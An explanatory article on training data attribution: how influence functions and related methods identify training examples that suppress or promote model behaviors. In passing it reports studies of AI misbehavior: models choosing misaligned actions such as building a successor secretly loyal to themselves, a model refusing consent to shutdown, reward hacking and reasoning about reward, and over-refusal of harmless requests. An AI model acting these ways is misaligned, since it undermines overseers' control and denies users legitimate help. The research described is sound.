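# Training examples that make unwanted model behavior less likely

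## What does it mean for a training example to suppress a behavior?

A training example is suppressive if including it in training makes the finished model less likely to show a particular behavior, and promoting if including it makes the behavior more likely. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Training runs a very large number of texts through the model and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Researchers use the term "training data attribution" for tracing a model's behavior to particular training examples, and they mostly look for promoting examples.

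### How training changes a model

A model's parameters are its internal numbers, and large models have billions of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns each token a probability, and researchers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, called the log-probability. An outcome that is certain has a log-probability of 0, one with a 50% chance has about −0.69, and one with a 1% chance has about −4.6. Adding the log-probabilities of a response's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole response. The loss on a training text is the same sum over its tokens with the sign flipped, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

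Training adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity, here the loss, changes when each parameter increases slightly. After each batch, the training algorithm moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. All texts share the same parameters, so a step taken for one text also changes the probabilities the model assigns to others.

A training example can be a web page, a prompt with its answer, or a pair of answers, depending on the stage of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters in the usual sequence of stages. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then midtrained them on a further 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. Next came supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million example conversations, and then preference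 tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

### Training with and without the example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a model's predictions would change if its training set had lacked a particular example. Answering this directly requires training two models, one on the full data and one on the same data without the example, and measuring the target behavior in both. If the model trained with the example shows less of the behavior, the example suppressed it. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines the influence of a group of examples in the same way.

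Tice and colleagues made this kind of comparison by measuring how often a model picks the misaligned one of two actions in a written scenario, such as building a successor system that is secretly loyal to the model instead of its developers. The baseline model, before any fine-tuning, picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. A second model, trained on the same sort of data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar choices and act well, picked it 9% of the time. On scenarios for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. As a group, these documents suppress misaligned choices. Filtering most discussion of AI out of the ordinary web text also lowered the rate, from 45% to 31%, so that discussion, as a group, promotes misaligned choices.

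Related training examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Near copies are the clearest case. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) use them as an objection to measuring influence by deleting examples one at a time. When one copy is deleted, the model still learns the same thing from the others, so the measured effect is close to zero even though the copies together matter.

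Chance also makes suppression hard to measure. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random batches, so the same dataset can yield different models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses. Comparing one run that includes the example with one that doesn't mixes the example's effect with chance. *MAGIC* (2025) adds that attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, rather than what an example did to one particular model. So "suppresses" is best read as "lowers on average over training runs". A fall from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be luck, although the error bars from Tice and colleagues cover eight prompt formats, not repeated training. One pair of runs would reveal almost nothing about the effect of a single web page, which must be tiny.

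The main obstacle to testing examples by retraining is the computing time required. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, Nvidia processors built for data centers, and those models are small by current standards. At that rate, testing a million documents one by one would take 20 billion chip-hours, without any repeats. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* calls repeated retraining "prohibitively expensive" for this reason. Researchers do retrain when they can work with a few large groups of examples, with small models, or with the short fine-tuning stage. For single examples in large models, they estimate the effect instead.

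### The influence function

The standard estimate replaces deletion with a tiny change of weight. Suppose that one training example, z, counts for slightly more than before, by an amount ε. The parameters that minimize the total loss then shift slightly, and so does the target behavior. The influence score is the rate at which the behavior changes per unit of ε, starting from ε = 0. Koh and Liang brought the formula into deep learning from robust statistics:

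I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the training example, points in the direction that would make the model worse at predicting z. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the parameter shift in directions where the loss on the rest of the data would rise steeply and enlarges it where that loss would hardly change. ∇f is the gradient of f, the number that represents the target behavior, and it converts the parameter shift into a change in behavior. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, take f to be the log-probability of a chosen response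 to a chosen prompt. Deleting z from a set of N examples means setting ε to −1/N, so the same score also predicts the effect of deletion, in the opposite direction.

H is too large to invert directly. It has a row and a column for every parameter, which means more than 10²¹ entries for the 52-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied. They first replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a closely related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. They then approximate this matrix with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the network's layers as independent, leaving one block of the matrix per layer. EK-FAC builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together.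 For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, while each of the smaller matrices has a million. The two matrices determine a set of directions in parameter space, and EK-FAC then corrects the eigenvalues by measuring the curvature along each direction again.

Estimating the curvature takes little compute with EK-FAC, but the method still needs a gradient for every candidate text. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of their corpus. They also looked only at texts with positive scores.

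The score may not match the counterfactual, because its derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Developers of large models don't reach such a point and usually don't try to. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that for neural networks the scores are often a poor match to retraining without the example. They agree much better with the change that results from adjusting the finished model to fit z a little better, with a penalty for moving its parameters or its outputs on other data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) says a major lesson of recent work is to distinguish the quantity one wants from the approximation used to estimate it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues found that deleting or double-counting the highest- and lowest-scoring examples often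 did not change behavior as predicted.

### Signs and older names

Negative influence here means a score below zero when f rises with the target behavior, so the estimate predicts that more weight on the example reduces the behavior. Papers differ on the sign because it depends on whether f rises or falls with the behavior, as a toy model with one parameter shows. In this model, the log-probability of an unwanted answer rises by 3 per unit of the parameter, the loss on a training example rises by 4 per unit, and the curvature is 2. If f is the log-probability, the score is −3 × ½ × 4 = −6. With ε = 0.01, the formula predicts that a log-probability of −2.00 falls to −2.06, which lowers the probability from 13.5% to 12.7%. If f is instead the loss on the same answer, its gradient is −3 and the score is +6, but the predicted effect is the same, with the loss rising from 2.00 to 2.06.

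Koh and Liang use the loss on a test example as f, so a suppressive example gets a positive score. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow them in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) adds an extra minus sign to the score, and a negative score again means that removing the example would raise the model's confidence in its prediction. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, doesn't use the Hessian and instead sums the products of the training and test gradients over checkpoints saved during training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a positive product means that the training step reduces the test loss, and a negative product means that the step increases it.

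| Work | What the score measures | Sign for an example predicted to suppress the output |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | change in loss | positive |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | change in loss | positive |
| *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* | change in loss, sign flipped | negative |
| Garima and colleagues | reduction in loss | negative |
| Grosse and colleagues | change in log-probability | negative |
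| Luo and colleagues | change in average log-probability | negative |

Older papers on classifiers use different terms for the two signs. Koh and Liang call a training example helpful if removing it would raise the test loss and harmful if removing it would lower the loss. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, call examples excitatory if they raise the network's score for a class and inhibitory if they suppress it. In their example, a network labeled a photograph of an antelope "deer", and the strongest inhibitory examples were training images that showed antelopes next to other animals and were labeled as the other animal. Garima and colleagues chose proponents and opponents, as more neutral terms, for examples that lower and raise the loss. These terms match excitatory and inhibitory only when the network classifies the test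 image correctly. When the network is wrong, an example that strengthens the wrong answer is excitatory for that answer and an opponent of the right one.

### Content, score and effect

Training on text that condemns a behavior can promote the behavior rather than suppress it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 16.7% without any fine-tuning and 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings. Every output of the warning-trained model also included the warning, so it had learned to produce the label and the code together. The study is too small to settle whether the warnings helped slightly (all the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about thirty outputs per condition), but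 the increase over the rate without fine-tuning is large.

A training example can have a negative score without expressing disapproval of the behavior. Luo and colleagues measured abstention, the tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer, and ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on it. One example from the negative end pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a fluent answer comparing them. It shows an assistant answering where it could have declined, but doesn't argue against admitting ignorance. Koh and Liang found something similar in images of handwritten digits, where a training image of a 7 could make a model less likely to read another 7 correctly, because the model treated the two images as very different.

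Abstention is also a behavior that developers want, so the music example's negative score makes it undesirable. Luo and colleagues call it "supposedly harmful" because the label rests on a prediction. Similarly, an example with a negative score for refusing dangerous requests may weaken refusal, while a negative score for complying with such requests would be desirable.

The effect on a retrained model is also a separate fact, and it depends on both the example and the target behavior. The same documents can suppress one behavior and promote a closely related one. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the training of several Anthropic models on synthetic documents stating that Claude, the company's assistant, never engages in reward hacking, which means earning a high score by defeating the purpose of a task. In the largest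 model of one series, reward hacking fell modestly, from 4.7% to 3.5% of responses, but a classifier found that reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%. The team attributes this rise to some of the documents also saying that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

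## Why does learning one text make another output less likely?

In any context, the probabilities a language model assigns to the possible next tokens add up to one, so a training step that makes one token more likely makes others less likely. The same is true of whole responses to a prompt. Training on a text can also make an output less likely in a different context, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

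### Competition within one context

A model computes a number called a logit for each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. When a training text continues with token B, one gradient step on the logits raises B's logit in proportion to 1 minus B's probability and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

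Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One training step on B, applied directly to the logits, changes them in proportion to −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. Each log-probability changes by the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. That average is −0.08 here, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to −0.42, +0.78 and −0.12. The table compares this case with one in which A starts out dominant.

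| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First case:** starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Change in logit | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.42 | +0.78 | −0.12 |
| Probability after a step of size 0.1 | 0.479 | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| **Second case:** starting probability | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in logit | −0.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.24 | +1.46 | +0.46 |
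| Probability after a step of size 0.1 | 0.780 | 0.116 | 0.105 |

In the second case C becomes more likely, although the model trained only on B. A's probability falls by about 0.020, B's rises by about 0.016, and C's rises by the rest. C's logit falls, which matches a rule that *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives for reinforcement learning: rewarding one token lowers the logits of all the others. But A's logit falls eight times as far, and probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so C still becomes more likely. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes ordinary training as forcing down the probabilities of competing tokens. This is true of the competitors' total probability and, in this simple setting, of the strongest competitor's probability, but a weak competitor can become more likely.

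If A is the unwanted answer, training on B makes it less likely in both cases, but in the second case it also makes C more likely, and C may be just as unwanted. A developer who measures only the probability of A would miss this. The second case is also more realistic, since pretrained models often put most of their probability on a few tokens.

### Training directly against an output

Some methods reverse the gradient step to make a chosen output less likely, which flips every sign in the table. Pushing B down in the second case changes the log-probabilities in proportion to +0.24 for A, −1.46 for B and −0.46 for C. B and C both become less likely, and A, which was already dominant, gains all the probability they lose. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the general rule that when a step pushes one token down, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability,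 so the most likely alternative gains the most.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain a puzzle in direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference-tuning method that raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. During long DPO runs, the log-probabilities of both answers fell, as did those of nearly every other response they tracked. The lost probability went to the tokens the model already ranked first. The log-probability of a response made of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

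The effect is worst when the rejected output is already unlikely, so Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones more likely, and then ran DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one trained the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

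### Effects on other prompts

For two different prompts, the effect of a training step depends on how similar the model's gradients are on them. Ren and Sutherland write the change in the log-probabilities of the answers to a prompt x′, after one step on prompt x with answer y, as approximately

Δ log p(x′) = −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the step size. G is the gap between the model's probabilities on the training prompt and the answer it is learning, and it shrinks as the model learns that answer. K is the product of the logit gradients on the two prompts, and it determines how much of the step carries over from one to the other. A subtracts the weighted average, as in the three-answer example.

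Suppose the model takes the first step in the table, on a prompt where A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On a second prompt, their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and K passes on half of each logit change. The log-probabilities on the second prompt then change in proportion to −0.075, +0.525 and +0.075, so learning B makes C more likely there, even though it makes C less likely on the first prompt. If K were zero, the probabilities on the second prompt would stay the same, and if K were negative, learning B on the first prompt would make B less likely on the second.

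Ren and Sutherland illustrate the carry-over with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Learning that an image shows a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but has little effect on images that look different. Any probability that "4" gains on an image of a 9 must come from the other digits, including 9. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls two examples contradictory when learning either one lowers the model's confidence on the other. Such pairs are likely when the model processes two inputs similarly but they call for different outputs. Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, may be an example. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, using only the first token of the answer to simplify the calculation.

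The formula extends to any target behavior f. One training step on example z changes f by about −η · ∇f · ∇L(z), which is the influence score with the step size in place of the inverse Hessian. The step lowers f if the direction that reduces the loss on z also reduces f.

#### Similar responses rise, then fall

Similarity to a trained text can make another text more likely, while competition for probability can make it less likely. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of various responses to 500 of those prompts. The answers in the training set became steadily more likely. Rephrasings of those answers, rejected answers and unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, although none of these was in the training data.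 Random strings of words and shuffled versions of the trained answers became less likely from the start.

On this account, learning an answer raises the probability of responses that resemble it, but it also takes probability from all other responses, because the total is fixed. The first effect weakens as the gap G closes, while the trained answer keeps taking probability, so even similar responses eventually become less likely. Random words get almost no benefit from the first effect. Ren also checked the timing and found that generic English sentences usually began to decline earlier than good answers to other prompts, which resemble the trained answers more closely.

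The exception was the training answer to a different question, which kept becoming more likely because the model was also learning it directly as the answer to that other question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with material from the answer to another.

#### What counts as similar

Two texts can have similar gradients without having similar content. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) wrote short factual sentences about invented entities that Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, couldn't have seen before. To measure the effect of each sentence directly, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on it and recorded how the loss on all the other sentences changed.

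The effects depended much more on shared words than on meaning. Training on the statement that A belongs to B also raised the probability of the false converse, that B belongs to A. Training on "a {A} is a {B}" and "all {B}s have a {C}" barely changed the probability of the conclusion that an A has a C. Given the same facts in the prompt instead, the model handled most of these inferences much better.

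A denial usually shares most of its words with the claim it denies, so these results give some reason to expect that training on denials can make a model more likely to output the denied claims. The results would also fit Enkhbayar's finding that a model trained on code wrapped in warnings still learned to write insecure code. But they come from one small model and artificial sentences, and longer training on varied documents may work differently.

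The experiment also shows a limit of the one-step formula. When f is the loss on another text, the product of the gradients is the same in both directions, so learning sentence 1 should change the loss on sentence 2 as much as learning sentence 2 changes the loss on sentence 1. Matelsky and colleagues found roughly this symmetry in a small image classifier but not in Phi-3.

### Why influence scores add up to zero

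When training has run to completion, some negative influence is unavoidable. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradient of that loss is zero, so the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero. In the formula for the influence score, only the last factor, ∇L(z), differs from one example to the next. Adding up the scores of the whole training set gives

Σ I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(z) = 0

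The scores sum to zero for any target behavior, so unless every score is zero, some must be negative and others positive. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), a statistics paper on how far conclusions depend on a small part of the data, states this result for a broad class of estimates that includes ordinary regression. Intuitively, doubling the weight of every example leaves the best parameters unchanged, so the effects of adding weight to each example must cancel out.

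Suppose a training set consists of ten texts with the same prompt, of which five give answer A, three give B and two give C. A fully trained model assigns these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One more training step on an A text changes the log-probability of B in proportion to −0.42, a step on a B text in proportion to +0.78, and a step on a C text in proportion to −0.12. These changes sum to zero over the whole set, since 5 × (−0.42) + 3 × 0.78 + 2 × (−0.12) = 0. Including the inverse Hessian changes the individual values but not their sum.

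Seven of the ten texts suppress B by diluting it, though none contains an argument against it. Adding another A text would cut B's share of the set from 3 in 10 to 3 in 11. Because the average score is zero, a negative score means only that an example supports the behavior less than the average training example does. A small negative score may reflect only dilution, so a large one is more informative. The zero average also doesn't determine how many scores are negative, since a few strongly positive examples can balance many weakly negative ones.

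#### When the scores don't cancel

The cancellation and the influence function both require training to have reached a minimum. Koh and Liang also assume a strictly convex loss, whose surface is a single bowl, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the Hessian has an inverse. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that large language models rarely reach a minimum, partly because developers often train them on each text only once.

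If training stops early, the sum of the scores reflects how further training would change the behavior. Suppose the model in the ten-text example has only reached probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The one-step effects on B then add up to +1.4, because more training would raise B toward 0.3. In an extreme case, all the scores could have the same sign.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, also keeps the scores from canceling out. At the minimum of the penalized loss, the examples' total gradient balances the penalty's gradient, so the scores add up to zero only if the penalty is included in the sum.

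The scores sum to zero over the full training set. A random sample of that set should have an average score near zero, but texts that researchers select for their relevance to a query may not. Pretraining texts scored on a fine-tuned model may not either, because fine-tuning moves the model away from any minimum of the pretraining loss. EK-FAC and the small constant added to the Hessian don't affect the zero sum, since they change only the matrix that all the examples share. But if researchers divide each score by the size of that example's gradient, the scores no longer have to sum to zero.

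### Signs that change during training

The standard influence function gives two copies of a text the same score, even if the model trained on one at the start and the other at the end. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing an example from the specific training step that used it. Their formula tracks that effect through all the later steps, which can weaken it. If many later texts cover quantum computing, for instance, an early text on the subject has less effect on the finished model.

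In a 410-million-parameter model, texts had the most influence during a very short period at the start of training and again toward the end, with a long stretch of low influence between. Choosing better data only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. These results are about the size of an example's influence. To see whether its sign can also change, researchers need a score they can compute at any point in training.

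#### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed such a score. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of nearby parameter settings, in which settings with a lower training loss count for more. The Bayesian influence of an example is the rate at which the average of f over the cloud changes as the example gains weight. It works out to

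BIF(z) = −Cov(L(z), f)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together across the cloud. If the settings that fit z well tend to show less of the target behavior, the loss on z and f rise and fall together. The covariance is then positive and the score negative, which predicts suppression.

To sample the cloud, Kreer and colleagues start from the trained model and take repeated gradient steps with random noise, using a penalty to keep the parameters from drifting too far. They record the loss on z and the value of f along the way, then compute the covariance between the two without computing the Hessian. When the assumptions behind the standard influence function hold, the new score approximately equals the old one. The new scores add up to minus the covariance between f and the total training loss, so their sum need not be exactly zero.

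In retraining experiments, the method predicted the effects of changing the data about as well as the best existing methods. However, the noisy steps may not sample the cloud accurately, and Kreer and colleagues have no rigorous way to choose how widely the cloud should spread, even though the score's meaning depends partly on that choice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has since used the same covariance to look for anomalies in models.

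#### Why a transition can reverse the sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use this score to argue that one example's influence on another can change sign when a model passes from one stage of learning to the next. They measure the first example's effect on the model's loss on the second, so a negative score means that the first example helps the model learn the second. The account below reverses their signs.

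During a transition, the cloud of plausible settings splits between two regions, U for the old way of solving the task and V for the new one. Let u and v be the shares of the cloud in each, so that u + v = 1. The covariance between the losses on examples 1 and 2 is then

Cov = u · Cov(U) + v · Cov(V) + u · v · d₁ · d₂

The first two terms average the covariances inside the regions. In the third term, d₁ and d₂ are each example's difference in average loss between the regions. This term is zero when the whole cloud is in one region and largest when the split is even. If moving to the new region lowers the loss on both examples, the term is positive, and learning one helps with the other.

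Suppose the covariance is −0.1 inside each region, so example 1 slightly suppresses example 2. Suppose also that the new region lowers the loss on example 1 by 2 and on example 2 by 1. When the split between the two regions is even, the third term adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the total covariance is +0.4. Example 1 therefore promotes example 2 during the transition and suppresses it again afterward. The sign can also change permanently if the covariances inside the two regions have opposite signs.

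#### The dog and the sparrow

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another.

At first, training on the dog improves the network's output for the sparrow, since both are animals, and worsens its output for the pine. Later, when the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog worsens its output for the sparrow. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the gap G has changed. Once the network has learned what animals have in common, the dog example mainly teaches features of mammals, which are wrong for a sparrow.

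To check the scores, the team retrained the network without the dog and compared the losses throughout training. The pattern was similar, with the same reversal. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the team plotted the scores using the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results. But a mathematical derivation for this network, which doesn't need sampling settings, gives the same pattern.

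In another test, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time, starting at different points. Removing it improved the network's learning of the cat most at around pass 6,000, where the scores predicted the dog would do the most harm, and worsened it most at around pass 3,000. The effect on the sparrow peaked earlier, as expected if the network separates mammals from birds before dogs from cats. They measured the loss only during each window, so this test shows how the dog affected learning at the time, not whether it suppressed anything in the finished network.

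#### Language models

Lee and colleagues then looked at Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They grouped tokens by their role in the text and averaged the scores between groups. Very early in training, learning to predict either opening or closing brackets helped the model predict the other. This relationship soon reversed, as the model learned to tell them apart. The pattern resembles the dog and sparrow example, but at the level of single tokens. The evidence is weaker here because the team didn't retrain a model to confirm the reversal.

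The researchers did use an intervention to test a related finding. Language models learn at some point to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. As a 14-million-parameter model acquired this ability, the scores between tokens in such patterns rose sharply. Giving these tokens more weight just as the ability began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier. This supports the claim that timing matters, although the intervention promoted a behavior rather than suppressing one.

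A score from the end of training can therefore miss an example's earlier effects. Lee and colleagues point out a different problem with methods that add up contributions over many checkpoints, such as TracIn. If an example promotes a behavior in one stage of training and suppresses it in another, the two contributions can cancel. The total may still be a fair estimate of the example's overall effect, but a value near zero could mean either that the example never affected the behavior or that it had opposite effects at different stages.

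## How often do studies report negative influence, and what do they find?

When a method gives every training text a positive or negative score, studies often describe only the texts at the positive end. In a sample of seven attribution papers from 2025 and 2026, two discuss particular examples with negative scores. This doesn't show how common negative scores are, because a study can compute millions of them and discuss none. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found that 16% of the texts used to train a small language model had negative value, but it measured the model's general ability to predict text, not a misbehavior.

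### Early work on large models

When Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, they set negative scores aside and looked for the texts that most raise the probability of a chosen response. They studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one response, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the highest-scoring text for that response was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer tells the crew that it enjoys working with them.

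Grosse and colleagues also asked whether responses depend on a few texts or on many. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the texts they scored accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. This calculation left out every text with a negative score. They warn in a footnote that the omission may distort the result, because some of the scores may be roughly random, with positive and negative values that largely cancel out.

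Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts have a score of 1, 495 have a score of 0.02, and 495 have a score of −0.02. The strong texts contribute 10 and the weak positive ones 9.9, so the top 1% of texts accounts for about half of the positive influence. But the weak positive and negative texts cancel out, so the 10 strong texts account for the whole net effect. Dropping the negative scores therefore makes influence look more widely spread than it is. Adding up all the scores isn't a good alternative, because they sum to zero over a full training set at a minimum of the loss.

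The team also divided each text's score among its tokens. This helped them find the passage that mattered, but they learned little from the signs of individual tokens' scores. The gradient at one token depends on the tokens before and after it, so its score doesn't reflect that token alone. This problem doesn't affect the sign of a whole text's score, which is a prediction that researchers can test by retraining.

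### The negative end of a full ranking

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examined the documents with the most positive and the most negative influence. The team used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 80 main questions, half factual and half mathematical, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. To compare long and short answers, the team divided each score by how much information the answer contained.

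The negative half of the rankings resembled the positive half in the size of the scores and the mix of sources. For math questions, documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common at the top of the smaller model's rankings as in the pretraining data, and 62 times as common at the top of the larger model's. For factual questions, Wikipedia and a collection of math and trivia texts were the most overrepresented sources at the top. The researchers call the patterns at the bottom "almost identical" to those at the top.

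Ruis and colleagues then classified the content of documents that often appeared among the 5,000 highest or lowest ranked for the smaller model's math questions. Code made up the vast majority at both ends of the ranking but only a small part of random samples. A developer who saw only the top of the ranking could easily conclude that all code helps, but the full result leaves open whether more code would help. The paper cites training experiments in which code improved reasoning, and it leaves to future work which kinds of code have positive or negative influence.

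Even a document with part of the right answer can rank near the bottom. For one arithmetic question, the team found the two steps of the solution in separate documents, which ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million.

### Relevance and sign

The two ends of the ranking would resemble each other if relevance determined the size of a score and something else determined its sign. The influence score is a product of two gradients, adjusted for curvature. It is close to zero when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, as those of unrelated texts tend to be in a model with billions of parameters. A page about gardening would therefore land somewhere in the middle of the ranking for a question about slope. To reach either end, a text has to affect parameters that matter for the response.

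Ren and Sutherland's formula separates how similarly the model treats two prompts from which answer the text teaches. The first factor, reflected in K, scales the effect, and the second determines its sign when K is positive. For a question about slope, a page that uses the same steps as the model's answer might get a large positive score, while a page that solves the problem correctly in another notation might get a large negative one.

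Ruis and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results rule out some simpler ones. Code doesn't dominate both ends merely because it has large gradients, since the resemblance remained in the analysis of sources, which divided each score by the size of the document's gradient. Chance doesn't explain the resemblance either, because it would make a document's sign vary from question to question. For two slope questions with different numbers and the same steps, the scores of all 5 million documents had a correlation of 0.89, so the strongest scores must mostly have had the same sign on both questions. Most pairs of questions had lower correlations, and some of the agreement came from formatting.

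The signs of the scores didn't carry over from one model to the other. On the questions that both models answered, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. Some of this difference may come from the wording of their answers, but the correlation was still only 0.19 for a question that both answered in the same words. A negative score therefore depends on the response and the model as well as the document, so developers who want to reuse a list of suppressive documents for a larger model have reason to recompute the scores.

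Ruis and colleagues suggest that certain documents have negative influence on a whole type of answer. They included control questions that resembled the math questions but needed no reasoning, such as one that states the slope of a line and then asks for it. For one pair of these, the negative scores had a correlation of 0.44 and the positive scores only about 0.2, though a single pair is weak evidence.

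#### Refusals among the promoting examples

If the sign of an example's influence depended only on what its text recommends, refusals of harmful requests would have negative scores for harmful answers. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *DATE-LM*. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and ranked all the examples by their influence on other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe responses to toxic prompts, many of them refusals.

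With EK-FAC on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the detection score fell from 0.609 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect. The score for Wildguard, a classifier that rates each example by its content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had ranked many of the safe responses among the top 100 examples, which Jiao and colleagues attribute to similar style. Large scores are expected for these refusals because they were relevant, but the ones in the top 100 should have been near the bottom of the ranking, not the top. The benchmark covers only the top of the ranking, so we can't tell from it how many other refusals had strongly negative scores.

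#### Comparing two responses

Researchers can remove much of the effect of relevance by comparing two responses that differ only in the property of interest. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for grammar, with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They subtracted a text's score for the wrong sentence from its score for the right one. A text about injured boys may promote both sentences, and the subtraction cancels most of that shared effect. If the result is negative, the text favors the wrong sentence, even if both scores are positive.

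For two of the four grammatical patterns studied, scores for the correct sentence alone weren't enough to find the relevant training texts. The subtraction helped, but more for some patterns than others. In the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten texts contained the pattern in the best case and at most 30% in the worst. The method also requires a suitable alternative response. For a misbehavior, that could be a refusal of the same request, and a negative difference would then mean the text favors the refusal over the harmful answer.

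### Counting negative values

Wang and colleagues measured negative influence during training instead of afterward. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain by crediting each participant with the average of what it adds to every possible group of the others. Computing it directly would require training a model on each of many subsets of the data. The team instead applied the rule to each training step, measuring how much each text's part of the update changed the loss on a validation set, and added up the results.

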